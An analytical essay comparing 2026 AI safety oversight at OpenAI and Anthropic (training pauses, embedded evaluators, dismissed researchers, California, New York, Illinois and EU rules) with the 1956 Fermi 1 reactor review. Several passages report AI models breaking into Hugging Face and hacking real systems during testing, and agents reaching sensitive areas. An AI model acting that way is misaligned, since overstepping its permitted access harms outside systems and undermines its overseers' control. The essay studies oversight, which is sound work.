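In September 2026, OpenAI moved towards firmer rules for pausing training. 卜 reported that under the company's new training guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The company should also have a plan to immediately pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety argument. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported on 29 September that OpenAI had just paused training of its newest models, after growing reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive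 areas and behaving unexpectedly.

The automatic pause would probably not have prevented the mistake of 27 June, because staff did respond to that alert. The monitoring rule that OpenAI had announced in August is more relevant. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within thirty minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. The June alert was genuine, so under this rule staff should have stopped the test if the system had given the alert its highest priority.

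### Training under a conditional permit

OpenAI's handling of Astra resembles the AEC's conditional permit for Fermi 1. In 1956 the AEC let PRDC build the reactor while research continued, but withheld permission to run it. In August 2026 OpenAI let smaller training runs continue but held back the largest run and the release. The AEC and OpenAI both expected the work they allowed to supply some of the missing evidence. The smaller runs served much the same purpose as the low-power tests Hans Bethe recommended for PRDC, in which engineers would look for signs of instability before raising the power.

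In both cases, too, the people who would judge the evidence wanted the project to succeed, and money already spent made stopping less attractive. But PRDC had to satisfy a separate body, and after 1957 it faced a public hearing and a published report from the Safeguards Committee. OpenAI, by contrast, set the conditions for its own work, decided when it had met them and announced the result.

The comparison does not hold for harm that could occur before a reactor starts up or a model is released. PRDC's reactor started up in August 1963, seven years after the AEC granted the permit. Until then, a mistake about its safety could waste money but could not irradiate anyone. An AI model can do harm as soon as its developer lets it use tools. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had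 also hacked real systems during testing before release. A thief could also copy a model that its developer never meant to release.

This changes the value of working while a safety question is unresolved, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer takes eight weeks to find out whether a model is safe, and each week of running it carries a 0.5 per cent chance of a serious incident. Stronger controls would reduce the weekly chance to 0.05 per cent.

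- with weak controls: 1 − 0.995⁸ = about 3.9%
- with strong controls: 1 − 0.9995⁸ = about 0.4%
- for a reactor without fuel: 0%, however long the research takes

The AEC could reasonably leave the hardest question until the end, but an AI developer that does the same takes a risk every week it trains the model or uses it internally, even if it eventually decides not to release it.

Training a model that can use tools is therefore more like running a reactor at low power than building one. PRDC needed an operating licence even for tests at 1 megawatt, half a per cent of the plant's planned heat output, and the Safeguards Committee reviewed the plant before those tests began. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a formal sign-off before a model first acts through tools inside the company. OpenAI's alignment test for internal use and its proposed safety cases for training are steps in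 that direction. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was describing separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. The company's commitments under Californian and European law are narrower. The framework it wrote for those laws covers released models, and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

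## Dissenters and outside reviewers at AI developers

Commissioner Thomas Murray's fixed term protected him when he disclosed the Safeguards Committee's conclusions in 1956, and nobody at an AI developer holds quite the same position.

A company director comes closest, since the chief executive cannot simply dismiss one. But directors normally owe the company confidentiality, and before a release OpenAI's management need not tell them that it has rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The reviewers who wrote the advice know about the rejection, but their employer can fire them. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let people from outside organisations work inside the company and publish some of what they find.

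### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In its first statement, OpenAI accused them of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information" and of "breaking the trust essential to our work", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Journal reported that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not disclose what the information was or who received it.

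The three researchers responded with a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. On 9 October OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that OpenAI had given him no more details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

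Both accounts of the facts could be accurate. An employee whose job includes talking to an investigator can still share something the company forbids sharing, such as a customer's private data. OpenAI could then dismiss the employee for breaking that rule and truthfully say it had no objection to the safety concern. But OpenAI has described its evidence only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the breach was serious or whether the company would have overlooked it in someone whose work was less awkward for it. The researchers' belief about OpenAI's motive is also hard to check, and Korbak himself says that what he was told concerned how he communicated, not his views.

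No public evidence shows that any of the three had formally advised against a release or a training run, so the dismissals were not part of an override. They are more relevant to whether outsiders would learn of one. In their letter, the researchers said they feared that "internal and external communications" about their dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing them. Employees who do not know which rule their colleagues broke cannot be sure how to stay within it, and the safest course is to tell outsiders nothing. An invented example shows where this would do most harm. Suppose that each employee who knows of a serious problem has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it, and that news of a dismissal lowers this to 10 per cent. The chance that at least one person reports the problem is:

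- if ten people know of it: 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = about 97% before the dismissal, and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = about 65% after it
- if two people know of it: 1 − 0.7² = 51% before, and 1 − 0.9² = 19% after

A widely known problem would probably still come out, but one that only two specialists understood probably would not. The calculation treats employees as deciding separately, but they watch one another, so one report may encourage others and one firing may silence a whole team. Nobody has published evidence of how OpenAI's staff reacted, and the three researchers, who had just lost their jobs, were in a poor position to measure it.

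### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could instead see this information and tell the public their conclusions.

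By then, METR had been working at Anthropic for two months. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff were there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although it had free use of Anthropic's models.

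Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can, however, demand redactions. METR's first report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

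METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of a censored report are much worse off if they don't know it was censored. Even with these disclosures, they have to trust METR's judgement, and METR admitted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

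Even so, METR told the public something it would not otherwise have learned. In a public report in August, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

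Anthropic's public statement, though not false, left out doubts that the private version contained. METR could point this out because it had read both. In 1956, by contrast, the Joint Committee had to learn from Murray that the Safeguards Committee's letter existed.

Before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company to restrain it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its criticism of Anthropic's wording in November is some evidence that these ties had not silenced it. Gyges also pointed out that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. This objection stands, because METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

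### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November the company named four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors missed.
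- Transluce is reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The embedded evaluators may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, and talk to the staff responsible, depending on the subject, according to OpenAI's announcement as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Outside testers usually had much less access before. Apollo Research had argued in September that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which began earlier in development. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research called for access equivalent to an employee's.

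OpenAI granted narrower access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its terms are not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the individual staff members, for example after checking for conflicts of interest, and decides on any request to see more. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI also restricts Apollo Research's conversations with employees. Apollo's assessors may speak to people OpenAI has approved in advance, but if anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor could read Slack, where OpenAI's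 staff message one another. OpenAI answered that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no industry standards existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

The company has a good security reason to control who passes secrets to visitors. After October's dismissals, the rule may also reassure staff by giving those on the approved list clear permission to talk. But it prevents worried employees who aren't on the list from speaking privately with an outsider who understands the subject, which is the option they would most need.

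Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If an employee told Apollo that the Safety Advisory Group had advised against a release, for example, Apollo might be able to publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, and readers would have to guess how important the statement was.

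OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. However, it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased, so this restriction could cover the kind of model that the public has most reason to ask about. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

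These terms still improve on what OpenAI offered a year earlier. The sample contract in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required outside testers to submit publications for "review and approval in writing", and the contract itself was confidential. A tester bound by it might have been unable to explain why a finding was missing, whereas Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as an essential condition.

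None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a release or a training run. Transluce's strongest power is to give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch. It can also complain to the committee about access or redactions. This partly fills a gap in OpenAI's framework, under which the committee has to ask for internal advice. But Transluce reviews tests and does not decide whether a particular model should go ahead, and its six-week pilot was due to begin only in early December.

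### California, New York and Illinois

A company can withdraw access it granted voluntarily, but not rights that employees or the public have by law. The four sets of rules that apply to the largest developers differ on what happens to internal advice, who may report it and whether outside review is mandatory.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use to the state. The law does not require them to publish their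 reviewers' recommendations or to disclose that management rejected one.

The Act might cover rejected advice indirectly, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could break this rule by announcing that its reviewers were satisfied when they had refused to give assurance, but probably not by releasing the model without mentioning its reviewers.

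SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for giving certain information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports and the company's responses with their directors and officers at least quarterly. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

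The events of 1956 and 2026 show two gaps in this protection. The first is that it covers only some reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An AI reviewer might have too little evidence that a system is safe without having evidence that it is dangerous, as the Safeguards Committee did in June 1956. That reviewer might not meet the test of specific danger, and would then need to show that the company had broken the Act, for instance by ignoring its own framework.

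The other gap is that SB 53 protects disclosures only to listed recipients, which do not include METR or journalists. If Korbak had given METR evidence of a catastrophic danger, SB 53 would not have protected that disclosure alone, though he could have taken the same evidence to the Attorney General. The section also protects only employees, so it does not cover outside directors or embedded assessors.

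New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, as The Paypers explained in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act does not require an independent audit or the publication of internal advice. It has no whistleblower section, but Section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects workers who tell a supervisor or a public body about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. A reviewer who is merely unsure would have much the same difficulty with that wording as with California's.

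Illinois went further on outside checks. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors would have good reason to ask for reviewers' recommendations, which are among the best evidence of whether a company takes its safety process seriously. But an annual audit may come months after the release in question. The state's general Whistleblower Act protects employees who report to government agencies about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

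### The European code

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

The code comes closest to covering internal advice. A developer that signs must send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must justify accepting the remaining risk, describe how the company decided to proceed, and disclose whether input from outsiders, including independent evaluators, informed the decision. The code does not expressly ask for the recommendation of the company's own reviewers, but if those reviewers objected, it would be hard to describe the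 process honestly without mentioning it. The public gets at most a summary of the report.

Signatories also promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. In limited circumstances it also protects people who go public, for example when they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody has acted in time. The code requires independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. This evaluation tests the model, whereas an audit would examine the company's conduct.

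| Law | Applies from | Internal advice against a release | People who report it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No duty to publish it | Protects safety staff who tell managers, the Attorney General or federal authorities | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No duty to publish it | General labour law protects reports of specific danger | None required |
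| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Auditors may ask for it | General whistleblower law protects reports to government agencies | Annual audit from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and code | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Developer explains its decision to the AI Office | EU directive protects reports of breaches | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |

### The reforms of 1957 and the AI laws

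After the Fermi 1 dispute, Congress made the Safeguards Committee a statutory body, made its advice public and required a hearing on every power reactor. The AI laws include only small parts of these reforms.

The closest thing to a statutory review body is the EU's scientific panel of independent experts, created by the AI Act. It can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Commission can then require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Neither METR nor Transluce has a comparable power. But the panel does not review each model before release, as the Safeguards Committee had to review each reactor, and it does not automatically see what a company's own reviewers wrote.

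None of the four sets of rules makes advice against a release public, so outsiders still depend on the company announcing it or an employee taking the risk of disclosing it. The rules also provide no equivalent of the Fermi 1 hearing, where opponents could question the experts under oath. The Midas Project, for example, could complain publicly about OpenAI's alleged breach of SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex and hope that the Attorney General would act, but it could not call OpenAI's reviewers as witnesses.

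A hearing would also be the hardest reform to copy. The evidence in PRDC's case took seven months to hear, which was manageable because the reactor was still years from completion. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so a model could be replaced before a hearing of that length ended. Publishing a reviewer's recommendation would take a few days at most.

### Trade secrets, security and candour

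Developers have a fair claim to keep some of this material private, because reviewers' reports can describe training methods and computing power that a competitor would like to copy. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence for a similar reason.

That is a good reason to withhold methods and figures, but a much weaker reason to withhold the recommendation. A competitor learns almost nothing useful from the sentence "the reviewers did not have enough information to give assurance". Under the 1957 Act, the committee's reports were published without their classified parts. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents it makes them publish, but they must keep the original for five years and, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, describe what kind of information they removed and why. The same rule could cover reviewers' advice.

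Security is harder, because publishing the reason for an objection can be dangerous. If reviewers oppose a release because they have found a way past a model's safeguards, the details would help anyone who wanted to use it. Delaying publication until the company has fixed the weakness would usually solve this, provided the delay has a limit and someone with power over the company sees the advice at once. Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI's board committee is a small example. A regulator would be a better recipient than a board committee, because directors share responsibility for the company's commercial success.

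The AEC argued that publication would make experts less frank. AI companies can make the same argument, and they have the added worry that a written doubt may become evidence in a lawsuit, as former OpenAI executives' recollections did in May 2026. Their lawyers may then advise reviewers to raise doubts aloud and write little down, which would leave even the companies' own directors with less to read.

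Publishing reviewers' advice without other protections could increase the pressure on them. An executive who knows that a recommendation will become public has a stronger reason to press for a favourable one, and a reviewer whom the company can fire has little protection. Abel Wolman could publicly oppose the Plum Brook reactor site in 1957 because he had a university post and only advised the government part-time. A rule requiring publication of AI reviewers' advice would therefore work better if the reviewers also had fixed terms, as the Safeguards Committee's members did after 1957, or worked for someone other than the developer. The rule would also have to preserve the reviewers' original text. If a manager had already removed an objection, as anonymous sources alleged about Google's review of Bard, the published version would suggest that nobody had objected.
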